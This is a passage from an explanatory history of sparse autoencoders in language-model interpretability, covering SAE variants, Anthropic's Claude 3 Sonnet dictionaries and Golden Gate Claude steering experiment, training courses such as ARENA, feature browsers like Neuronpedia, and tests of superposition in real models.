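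Google DeepMind's Gated SAEs, published in April 2024, split the encoder into two parts. One determines which latents are active, and the other determines how strongly. The penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer shrinks the values. In July the company published JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves any value above it unchanged. OpenAI's TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues point out that a fixed k may be too small for a complicated input and too large for a simple one. They also stress that more accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee more meaningful latents.

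In May 2024, Anthropic published results on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The team trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

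The team acknowledged that the set of features it had found was incomplete. For example, Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. They expected that finding a full set of features with the same method would take far more computation than training Claude had. Conjecture had worried about the same thing in 2022, on much weaker evidence.

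In June, OpenAI reported a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. The reconstruction error fell predictably with more computation, but if the fitted curve is right, 9 per cent of the variance would remain unexplained however much computation was used. When GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

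Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total. It covers every layer of two of the company's open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Anyone could download the autoencoders, so a student or a small research group could study latents throughout a capable model without paying to train their own.

Newer designs have since succeeded these dictionaries. They include BatchTopK, which shares a budget of active latents across many inputs, and transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority.

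### How large was the turn?

There seems to be no published count of SAE papers or projects by year. The closest is a survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which covers 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, with one from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these figures are not a growth curve. They searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, kept only studies that fitted their scope, and dated each study by the version they cited, so a 2024 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025. The figures show that work on SAEs continued well after the companies' large projects of 2024, but not what share of interpretability research it made up.

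### Did the toy models cause it?

The early researchers gave *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) as their reason for turning to sparse autoencoders. Conjecture's report opens with the paper's toy models. Cunningham and colleagues take their account of superposition from the paper, including the point that superposition helps only when features are sparse, and infer that sparse dictionary learning might recover the features. Bricken and colleagues describe the interim reports by others as independent work done "in response to Toy Models". In a comment on Conjecture's report, an Anthropic researcher said the company had recently been working on very similar things. So two groups had turned to the same method within about three months of the paper, as we would expect if it had prompted both.

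Citations can overstate a paper's influence, because researchers often cite a well-known paper to introduce a topic they would have worked on anyway. In this case, the timing also suggests influence. Until the autumn of 2023, SAEs had worked well on toy data but had given little more than tentative results on language models. People kept working on them, so they must have had some other reason to expect success. The toy models gave them one, because if features are sparse directions in superposition, sparse coding is the obvious tool for finding them.

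The idea of superposition was older than the toy models. In the SoLU paper, Elhage and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers often treated it as the default explanation for polysemantic neurons, mainly because it seemed more intuitive than the alternatives. They knew that researchers could try to address superposition after training, but expected preventing it to be easier. The toy models let specialists see and reproduce what many of them already assumed. "Toy Models of Superposition" also named dictionary learning as a way forward.

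From October 2023, the results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explain the move to them at least as well as the superposition explainers do. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post from 2024, begins with the previous year's finding that SAEs produce interpretable features in language models. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) write that the method attracted attention as a "scalable unsupervised approach", one that works on large models and needs no labelled examples. Either reason could convince someone who had not read a superposition explainer.

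The small amount of compute and manual work required probably mattered too. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, Cunningham and colleagues trained their dictionaries on about 7 million activations, very few by the standards of language models. GPT-4 had also just made it possible to score latents automatically. Before 2023, anyone who produced a dictionary with thousands of entries had to read them by hand.

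The effect of the companies' prestige is harder to separate from the effect of the explanation, because the toy models also came from Anthropic. SoLU offers a partial check. It came from the same company in the same year, with many of the same authors, and seemed to make neurons more readable with almost no loss in performance. Yet it started nothing on the scale of the move to SAEs, so a respected name was evidently not enough. However, because SoLU also had a technical weakness, which its inventors pointed out, we can't tell how much the name would have helped a method that worked.

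### The precedent of 2021

Before the toy models existed, Yun and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of tool as the later work on sparse autoencoders. Their paper, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, proposed that each word's vector inside a transformer is a sparse sum of elementary "transformer factors". They learned a single dictionary for the vectors from all the layers and interpreted each factor by looking at the texts that activated it most. The earlier finding that word embeddings break down into separate senses inspired this approach. They called the sum a "linear superposition", but meant only that the factors add up.

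The paper's approach was broadly the one SAE researchers took two years later, but no comparable wave of work followed it. Yann LeCun was a co-author, as was Bruno Olshausen, one of the two neuroscientists behind the sparse coding work of 1996. Despite these well-known names, dictionary learning on transformers was not enough to start the turn to SAEs, which also needed something that came later.

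The toy models were only one of the things that came after the work of Yun and colleagues, who used a slower, iterative form of sparse coding rather than an autoencoder and had no GPT-4 to describe their factors. In 2021 far fewer people worked on interpretability, and there was less public concern about language models, since ChatGPT did not appear until the end of 2022. With one earlier case and so many differences, the comparison can't show which of them mattered. That would require a case in which researchers had the faster method and the automatic scoring but not the theory, and no such case exists.

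The toy models probably led the first small groups to choose sparse autoencoders. The results of October 2023 and the large dictionaries of 2024 probably did more to bring in everyone else. Even for the first groups, the toy models may mainly have affected how soon they made that choice. Sharkey guessed that Conjecture's report had brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. He was judging his own report, not the toy models, but such a small figure suggests that others were close to trying the same thing by the end of 2022.

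## Courses, problem lists and software for newcomers

After the toy-models paper, newcomers who wanted to work on superposition could start from a public list of problems. By 2024 they could also take a free course, download trained dictionaries, and apply to a mentoring programme where other newcomers were already studying such dictionaries.

### Forty-five problems, none of them about SAEs

Neel Nanda, who had recorded the video walkthrough of the toy-models paper, wrote the post series 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability. The fifth post, *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, lists 45 problems, graded by difficulty from A to D. Many of the easier ones involve changing a single setting of the toy model, for example by making every active feature exactly 1 instead of a random value. Most of the harder ones require evidence from real language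 models. One is to find out whether the shapes from the toy models occur there, and Nanda thought opposite pairs were the most likely to appear. Another is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to detect a property such as "is a number" in a model's activations.

None of the 45 problems requires a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Nanda later wrote at the top of the post that work on SAEs "substantially changes the landscape of what problems matter here".

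The post also calls interference "alternating" when only one of two overlapping features is active and "simultaneous" when both are. The toy models mostly can't handle simultaneous interference, and two of the problems are to find out whether any model learns to.

Nanda warned newcomers not to assume that toy models are the easy option. They are fairly simple to analyse, but designing one that captures the part of a real network that matters is hard. In his first attempt, he put a ReLU on the middle layer and none on the output, and the model learned a large bias that bypassed the ReLU, much as in the 2022 experiment with neurons. He advised people to study real language models first.

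*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a public tracker for the series, let readers filter the problems by difficulty, see who was working on each one and ask for collaborators.

### A replication on one graphics card

After Bricken and colleagues published their results in October 2023, Nanda repeated the main experiment on an open one-layer language model with 2,048 neurons and released the code. His post, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, gave outsiders an idea of what such a project required. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and took about 12 hours to train on 2 billion tokens with a single A6000 graphics card. Nanda also released two trained SAEs and a notebook showing how to load them and interpret a latent.

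The core results held up. The SAE's reconstruction kept 92 per cent of the layer's contribution, whereas replacing the activations with their average kept 25 per cent. Six of the first eight latents Nanda looked at, excluding very rare ones, seemed interpretable. One responded to headlines and another to phrases like "and I". He called this anecdotal.

He also reported that his first few SAEs failed because the sparsity penalty was too strong and almost every latent died. In the working version, about 60 per cent of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and removing them barely affected the reconstruction. The encoder directions of these rare latents were nearly identical, and on one input 95 per cent of them fired together. An SAE trained from a different random start learned the same direction. Nanda couldn't work out what it meant, and when he forced the SAE to avoid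 it, the rare latents aligned with a new one.

A commenter suggested that these latents were on their way to dying. The penalty pushes a useless latent to fire as rarely as possible. One direction may achieve this best, in which case all the useless latents would drift towards it. Nanda found this persuasive. His replication, done outside Anthropic, later contributed to the company's own research when Templeton, Batson and Henighan took up his observation in a research note on dying features.

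### The ARENA exercises

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is an AI safety training course founded by Callum McDougall. People can attend it in person for four to five weeks or work through the material online for free. McDougall first released exercises on superposition and SAEs in late 2023, as *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*. Students fill in missing functions in a notebook, run tests on their code and compare it with published solutions.

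In one exercise, the student trains an SAE on a toy model that has learned to store five features in two dimensions. The student passes artificial data through the model and uses the pairs of numbers in its middle layer as the SAE's training data. Since the true feature directions are known, the student can plot the SAE's directions beside them and watch whether the two sets converge.

Some of the latents usually end up dead, meaning that they output zero on every input. A small change to a dead latent's weights has no effect, so ordinary training can't revive it. Suppose the five features form a regular pentagon of arrows of length 1, and the SAE has a working latent for all but one of them. It can still reconstruct the missing feature by activating the latents on either side, which point 72 degrees away. Each needs a value of 1/(2 cos 72°), about 1.62, for a total of 3.24, whereas a dedicated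 latent would need only 1. The sparsity penalty for that feature is therefore more than three times as high as it would be with one.

The student writes a resampling function, which finds latents that have stopped firing and gives them new weights so that they can start learning again. In McDougall's animation of the finished exercise, the resampled latents appear in red, and every copy of the SAE eventually finds all five features.

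This exercise is a good way to learn how the tool works, but the conditions are unusually easy. The data really do consist of a few sparse features, and McDougall chose to make them equally important. A student who has only done this exercise hasn't yet had to judge an SAE without knowing the true features.

By October 2024 the material had grown considerably. In McDougall's *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the toy models had become an optional warm-up, and by far the longest part was about using SAEs on real language models. Students build the parts of a latent's summary page, look for the latents involved in sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack, calculate how latents in different layers affect each other, and train their own SAEs. One of the training examples is OthelloGPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

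### What a self-taught student does

At least one reader went from an explainer to an experiment without a course. *Demonstrating Superposition*, a post on a personal website, opens with a line from the end of Alexander's 2023 essay, where he addresses readers who feel ready to contribute. The post then rebuilds the toy model behind the pentagon figure in C, using only the standard library, because ready-made software would have hidden the mathematics.

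Kaieda (2026) gives a more detailed account in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*. Kaieda began with optimisation, built a transformer from scratch, took the introduction to interpretability and then moved on to superposition. The toy exercises ran fast enough on an ordinary processor. The main difficulty, more than the mathematics, was keeping track of the shapes of large arrays of numbers. By August 2026 Kaieda had reproduced the pentagon but hadn't yet reached the exercises on SAEs in real language models. Kaieda was also planning an article on a trap in choosing an SAE's settings, which is that the latents can be unreadable even when the reconstruction loss is 0.0000. Conjecture found much the same on toy data in 2022.

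ARENA's online repository had 1,223 stars and 777 forks (copies other users have made) on 12 August 2026, according to Kaieda. These figures cover the entire course, so they don't measure how many people did the SAE exercises.

### Dictionaries that anyone could load

Training even a small SAE takes some skill, as Nanda's failed attempts show. In February 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* provided trained SAEs for one popular model, so newcomers could study it without training their own. Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind mentored the project through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. According to the post, advice from Anthropic and others made training faster.

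Joseph Bloom and David Chanin's library SAELens then gave people a standard way to load released SAEs, inspect them and train new ones. *SAELens Training* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) provides tutorials for each of these tasks. A student could choose a model and a layer, load a released dictionary, run text through the model and dictionary, and see which latents were active. The website Neuronpedia displayed many of the same latents in a browser. From mid-2024, anyone who wanted to study a larger model could use Gemma Scope.

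Shared dictionaries also let researchers compare SAEs on equal terms. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of tests and results for hundreds of open SAEs. Its co-authors include Bloom, Chanin and McDougall, who also made SAEs easy to use.

### Mentors, universities and schools

At least eight posts published between December 2023 and May 2024 link to Nanda's replication. They include a set of open dictionaries, tips for training SAEs on one-layer models, a study of vision transformers and a review of the MATS programme's winter cohort. These posts are far from a complete count of SAE projects, but they show that newcomers were building on one another's work within months.

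For summer 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks of supervised research with a stipend of $15,000 and $12,000 for computing. People often took ARENA's course before joining MATS. In the call for its ninth course, ARENA lists former participants who joined MATS and similar programmes, or who became engineers at organisations such as Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. ARENA was recruiting, so it naturally mentioned its successes, and the call doesn't give the share of participants who took these paths.

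Students on a machine learning course at Cambridge in 2022–23 reproduced the main toy-model results of Elhage and colleagues for a poster. More recently, *Sparse Autoencoders*, a set of notes for a statistics course, includes an exercise in which students generate data from known directions, train an SAE and compare what it learned with those directions. According to the notes, training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so doubling the dictionary size with fixed compute means halving the number of steps. In 2025 a project in MIT PRIMES, a research programme for school students, studied SAEs on a game-playing network.

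### What the courses teach now

ARENA still teaches SAEs, but now alongside other methods. McDougall's *New ARENA material* (2026) splits the long SAE unit in two. One half, on individual latents, is grouped with new exercises on linear probes and on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other half is part of a section on circuits. Kaieda's list of the 12 interpretability units includes three on SAEs, and the one that contains the toy models comes last.

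Participants in the in-person course can't cover all of this. ARENA's timetable for its eighth course, in May and June 2026, allows one week for transformers and interpretability together, and McDougall estimates that each new unit takes one or two days.

The new exercises also teach students to be more suspicious of results. In one, students have to find out why a steering experiment failed. McDougall argues that this kind of practice matters more now that coding assistants can quickly produce a plausible first version of an experiment.

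Other courses start with other topics. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, part of an online course on AI safety, has five main readings in its interpretability session. Two are about probes, and none is mainly about SAEs. In its first week on methods, Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* goes from probes to activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, spends its first four weeks on what interpretability is for before turning to any method. New researchers still work on SAEs, however. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a study by the company's fellowship programme of a new SAE variant.

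### Did ease of entry set the agenda?

There is a strong case that these courses, problem lists and software helped build the field. Newcomers had tasks they could finish, code they could check and mentors who knew the method. They didn't need a job at a large company, and some of their findings were useful to those companies.

But the same advantages could have drawn people to SAEs whether or not SAEs deserved the attention. Someone with 12 weeks for a project needs something to show at the end. An SAE almost guarantees that, because some of its latents will look meaningful within minutes, whereas a search for pentagons in a real language model may find nothing. Every new library, tutorial and experienced mentor makes the next SAE project easier than a project on something else.

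Ease of entry explains the growth of SAE research better than its beginning. Nanda's replication, the ARENA exercises and SAELens all came after the results of October 2023 or at about the same time, so they can't have caused the initial interest. Newcomers also had other accessible topics. Linear probes, for example, were on Nanda's list before SAEs were, and they take much less compute to train. Nobody seems to have collected data on what the participants would have studied otherwise, so any estimate of how much the tools shifted their choices is a guess.

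The courses and programmes that train newcomers also produced some of the strongest evidence against SAEs. A 2025 study from MATS found no consistent advantage for SAEs over simpler classifiers. Callum McDougall's list of posts includes Google DeepMind's report of negative results, in which the team announced that it was giving SAEs a lower priority. People who had learned or taught the method in these courses and programmes were evidently willing to publish results against it. But these results appeared about a year after the first SAE dictionaries became public, though a basic comparison with linear probes would have been possible immediately.

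## Feature browsers and Golden Gate Claude

Many people know sparse autoencoders only from demonstrations, such as a web page that displays latents or a chatbot that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. One good example is enough to prove that something can happen, and seeing it first-hand is more convincing than reading a number in a table. But one example doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere, especially if someone picked it because it looked good.

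### What a feature browser shows

Bricken and colleagues published their 2023 paper with a feature browser covering the latents of 90 dictionaries. They thought browsing it was the best way to get a sense of what they had found, because the latents were too varied to summarize briefly.

The page for their Arabic-script latent is typical. It shows texts that activate the latent, sampled from lower activation levels as well as the highest, with each token shaded by the latent's value. A histogram shows how often the latent takes each value. The page also lists the tokens the latent makes more likely to come next, here mostly Arabic characters or fragments of them. The researchers calculated this list by multiplying the latent's direction by the weights that lead from the layer to the output. Training the dictionary did not use those weights, so the match between the texts and the predicted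 tokens is a real check on the interpretation. The list is less reliable for deeper models, where later layers can change the latent's effect.

Browsers often add short labels from a language model, which let people search thousands of latents by topic.

All of this starts from a latent and finds matching texts, but Anthropic's browser also has a view that starts from a text. For each token in 25 sample texts, it shows every active latent, whether or not the latent makes sense there.

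### Neuronpedia

Anthropic's browser covers only its own dictionaries. Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin started in 2023, offers similar pages for dictionaries that others have released, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Visitors can also type in their own text and see which latents it activates.

The site stores scores for some of its labels. Language models produce these scores by testing whether a label fits the latent's activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for stored runs of one common test and found many for only one dictionary, from a single layer of GPT-2 small. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, only 12 of the first 1,200 latents had any. The newest of those runs dated from March 2026, so people were still adding to the site then.

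*ConceptTracer* (2026), which presents a tool for studying individual neurons, describes Neuronpedia as the only application its authors know of for interactively exploring a network's representations. The paper also notes that Neuronpedia focuses on latents from sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of computation to train, rather than on the model's own neurons.

### How Golden Gate Claude worked

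In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic describe the best-known latent, which comes from the largest dictionary they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the team trained the dictionary only on text. When they gave Claude the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, this latent had the highest average activation in each one.

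To find out what the latent did to Claude's answers, the team fixed its value, which they call clamping. They first split the activations a into the dictionary's reconstruction and the error that the reconstruction leaves. They then changed one latent in the reconstruction from its normal value f to a chosen value v, added the error back, and let the rest of the model run as usual. The decoder only adds up directions, so if d is the latent's direction, the new activations are

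a′ = a + (v − f)d.

Clamping leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, including whatever the dictionary does not reconstruct. On a text unrelated to the bridge, f is zero, so clamping adds v times the bridge direction. This is a form of steering in which the dictionary supplies the direction.

When the latent was set to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic released a version to the public on 23 May, two days after the paper, and announced it in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). The announcement doesn't give the value used for this version. Users could talk to it by clicking a bridge icon on Claude's website. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

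In *Golden Gate Claude*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2024) called the model "absurdly fun and weird". He asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". He also posted a recipe that involves pouring warm chocolate over the bridge and letting it dry so that pedestrians can still walk across. A notice warned users not to expect reasonable answers. The demonstration ended after about 24 hours.

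### In the news

The New York Times published an article to coincide with the paper, before the public demonstration. It discussed the work's limitations and quoted Chris Olah as saying that many challenges remained but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". He was probably referring to scale, since the team had worried that a method used successfully on a one-layer model might fail on a large one.

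A week after the demonstration, the newspaper's technology podcast, Hard Fork, interviewed Josh Batson, one of the researchers. According to the description of the episode, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), the experiment "represents a major breakthrough in understanding how large language models work". The paper's own summary is much more cautious, warning that the dictionary is incomplete and that the team had no rigorous way to tell whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computation.

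Anthropic encouraged a generous reading of the intervention. It called it "a precise, surgical change" and said that being able to find and alter features made the company more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work.

### What the bridge proves

Golden Gate Claude is good evidence that one latent has a causal effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues had interpreted the latent only from the texts and images that activate it. When they turned it on in conversations where it would normally be zero, the answers changed as the interpretation predicted. Turning it on would not have had this effect if the latent had merely reflected a pattern in the data that the model didn't use.

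Several other latents passed the same test. One activates on many kinds of coding errors, including misspelled variables and division by zero. Clamping it to three times its maximum made Claude report an error in a correct program, and clamping it to a large negative value made Claude give the output a faulty program would have produced without its bug. Clamping a latent for addition to five times its maximum made Claude treat a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as one that adds them, and answer 3.

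However, these experiments push latents far beyond their normal range. A direction that has an obvious effect at ten times its usual maximum may play a small or different role in normal use. Setting a latent to zero where it is normally active is a better test of that role. Templeton and colleagues also did this, but the public demonstration did not show it.

A working bridge latent doesn't imply that the dictionary is complete, either. The team thought it was probably orders of magnitude short of all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They added that a combination of other latents may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

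Anthropic also didn't compare the demonstration with a prompt. Telling the model to bring every answer round to the bridge would probably have had much the same effect. Anthropic pointed out that it hadn't used such a prompt, but this explains how the demonstration worked and doesn't show that steering worked better than prompting. Templeton and colleagues did try a simple alternative on a few other concepts. They took the activations for one or a few examples of a concept, subtracted those for counterexamples, and steered with the difference. This mostly failed, even where steering with the latents had worked. The team acknowledged that the result applied only to methods with very few examples and that they had not compared steering methods rigorously, as later benchmarks did.

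### Why latents can look cleaner than they are

A latent's strongest activations are usually its most consistent. The Golden Gate latent activates more weakly on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments, but a visitor would see none of these in a list of the 20 strongest examples. Neurons also look more consistent when judged only by their strongest activations, which was the main weakness of the SoLU ratings. Chen reports a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations also depend on the dataset in which researchers look for the top activations.

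Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about weak activations, because strong ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. This reasoning is easy to justify for the one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its value. Bricken and colleagues conceded that it was not conclusive for larger models. It also doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model processes an ordinary sentence, where many latents may be only weakly active.

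Researchers also choose which latents to display. Bricken and colleagues call the latents they studied in detail, including the one for Arabic, "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Templeton and colleagues likewise chose the Golden Gate latent and three others for their straightforward interpretations and said they were not representative. This choice matters a great deal because the dictionary is so large. If only 1 per cent of the roughly 12 million working latents in Claude's largest dictionary were clean, researchers could still choose from 120,000.

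A random sample avoids this problem, and both teams took one. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and the latents scored significantly higher on average. This is better evidence than the Golden Gate Bridge latent that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but it doesn't mean that the average latent is as clean.

A latent may be inactive on many texts that its label describes, even when the label fits every text on the page. In five of the random examples that Bricken and colleagues looked at, the Arabic latent is not active on the prefix "al-" ("the"). Another latent for Arabic script is active in exactly those places. "Arabic script" fairly describes what activates the first latent, but anyone who used that latent alone to detect Arabic would miss one of the most common parts of the language.

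Larger dictionaries can make this worse by splitting a concept across more latents. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest of Claude's three dictionaries corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

The page for a latent can't show which relevant texts the latent misses, because it displays only texts on which the latent is active. Finding the missed cases requires an independent collection of texts about the concept, which is easy to assemble for a script with its own set of characters but hard for something like deception. Templeton and colleagues say they had more trouble measuring how often latents miss relevant text than how often latents respond to irrelevant text. The missed cases could be the more serious problem for safety, since a latent for deception is unreliable for detecting lies if it is inactive during some of them.

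### Typing in a sentence

A visitor can get around some of these problems by choosing a text instead of a latent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in a 2025 account of why they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, suggest typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia and looking at which latents activate. They write that these latents "do not seem to perfectly correspond to a crisp explanation", that small activations often seem uninterpretable, and that latents can fail to activate where they should. This is an informal impression without counts, but it comes from a team that had trained hundreds of these dictionaries. They also accept that the latents have far more structure than chance would produce.

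The latents active on a typed sentence can look much messier than a random sample of latents, partly because some latents are active more often than others. Suppose a dictionary has 90 clear latents, each active on one token in 1,000, and ten obscure ones, each active on one token in ten. A random sample of latents would be about 90 per cent clear. But an average token would activate 0.09 clear latents and one obscure one, so about 92 per cent of the active latents would be obscure. Smith and colleagues make this point about automatic scores, which usually give every latent equal weight, and suggest weighting latents by how often they are active.

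The most active latents may also not be the ones that most affect the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and looked for the latents that made "sad" more likely than "happy". When they set latents to zero one at a time, the two with the largest effects were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. They also ranked the latents by average activation, excluding those that respond to the start of a text. The latent for wanting to be alone came first, but the next two were for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". A browser that sorts by activation would make individual words seem more important to the model's output than they were.

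### Ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, listed ten things that he would count as progress in Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. He gave a probability for each. He later judged that the paper had done three of the ten, the same three to which he had given more than a 50 per cent chance. They included a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. The seven it had not done included matching existing methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

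Casper also scored the paper against his expectations. For a prediction with probability p, the paper earned 1 − p if it did the thing and −p if it didn't. The total was −0.74, which he took to mean that the paper had underperformed. This total is the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities. The paper did three of the ten things, so he must have expected an average of 3.74. The shortfall is small, and he was judging predictions he had written himself.

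Casper praised the paper's experiments but thought it relied on cherry-picked examples and on tasks chosen because they suited the method. Golden Gate Claude, released two days later, fits that description well. His main complaint was that Anthropic hadn't started from a practical problem and shown that its method could compete with other ways of solving it. He was beginning to suspect that the research served more to make the company look safe than to make models safer.

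Casper also thought Anthropic's publicity had misled people outside the field. He cited a policy document in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. A reader objected that the error was the firm's, since Anthropic's researchers had always said that much remained to be done. Casper agreed that this was basically fair, but replied that confident headline claims still contributed to such misunderstandings.

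### Feasibility and outside checks

Casper's readers also defended the paper. Before May 2024, nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would produce anything readable in a commercial model, and few people outside the large companies could find out. Independent researchers could run many of the comparisons Casper wanted on smaller models, but they couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude. A few well-documented successes can show that the method is feasible, but showing that it is useful, which was Casper's concern, requires a comparison.

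Demonstrations also let outsiders check researchers' claims, though some allow much more checking than others. Users of Golden Gate Claude could ask any question, but they couldn't see the activations, turn the latent down or choose another one. Anthropic's 2023 browser is more open, and Bricken and colleagues invite readers to sort its latents at random and repeat the ratings themselves.

Neuronpedia goes further by making its stored test results available, and Chen used them to find a flaw in its label scores. In the test, a language model reads a label and a series of short texts with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. For each latent, the test uses 20 texts that activate it and five that don't. The activating texts are 17 tokens long and cropped around the token with the highest activation, so that token is ninth in 91 per cent of them.

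Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. On 500 random latents, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of text) was 0.979, while the language models given the labels scored 0.838. The stored results don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. A rule that used only the number of marks, which is less sensitive to the details of that reconstruction, scored 0.969.

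Chen's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it doesn't show that the language models used these shortcuts. The position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 cases for each of the two main models, and the models seldom followed it in those cases. The labels may therefore be about as good as their scores suggest, but a high score on this test is weak evidence that a label is good when a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher.

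## Measurements of real models against the toy model's predictions

Researchers have no list of a trained language model's features, so they test the toy model's predictions on real networks using stand-ins, such as two-word phrases, vocabulary tokens, categories from a dictionary, or groups of sparse-autoencoder latents. Their measurements apply to the model's features only if the stand-ins match those features.

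It is hard to check which feature a linear probe has found. Suppose a researcher trains one to detect politicians, using a list of names labelled as politicians or not. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that this probe can't distinguish a feature for politicians from a feature for anything political. If the list instead mixes politicians' names with random words, the probe may have found a feature for people.

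### Phrases that share neurons

Gurnee and colleagues came closest to observing superposition directly in language models. They studied seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes limited to a few neurons in one MLP layer.

In one experiment, researchers chose 21 phrases, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. They looked for neurons that fire on the whole phrase but not when either word appears with a different partner. They found many, and some picked out their phrase almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

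Several such neurons can still identify a phrase together. Suppose three neurons each output 2 for "social security" and as much as 5 for one other phrase, which is different for each neuron. No single neuron identifies "social security", but the three outputs add up to 6 for that phrase and to at most 5 for any other. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons that behave much like this. Their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data.

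Phrases suit superposition unusually well. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, far more than a model has neurons, but only one can end at any given token. These features are therefore never active together, which is the ideal case in the toy models. The experiment is good evidence that real models use superposition where it causes the least interference, but it's a poor guide to how much they use it elsewhere. The researchers also did the adding themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a later layer recovers the phrase in the same way, though one could.

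The weights are less direct evidence of superposition. A neuron that picks out one of many overlapping features needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that partial matches stay below its threshold. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias and found this pattern mainly in the early layers. They concluded that the first quarter of a model's MLP layers probably uses much more superposition than the rest.

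In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to respond to only one feature, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting one such neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the average increase was 0.2 per cent. This mixture of dedicated and shared neurons resembles the toy models, in which the most important features were the last to lose their dedicated neurons. However, they warn that proving a neuron has only one meaning is extremely difficult, because the neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

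If one neuron detects a feature poorly and three together detect it well, the feature may be in superposition, but it may also be a combination of simpler features. A model could represent living female football players with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. The phrase experiment partly avoids this problem, because its neurons mostly stay inactive when only one of the two words is present. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the strength of the evidence for them. A successful probe ranks near the bottom of their scale, and claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

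### Overlap between token vectors

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treated tokens as features. The last step of a language model uses a matrix with one vector for each token. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activations. There are more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so these vectors can't all be perpendicular.

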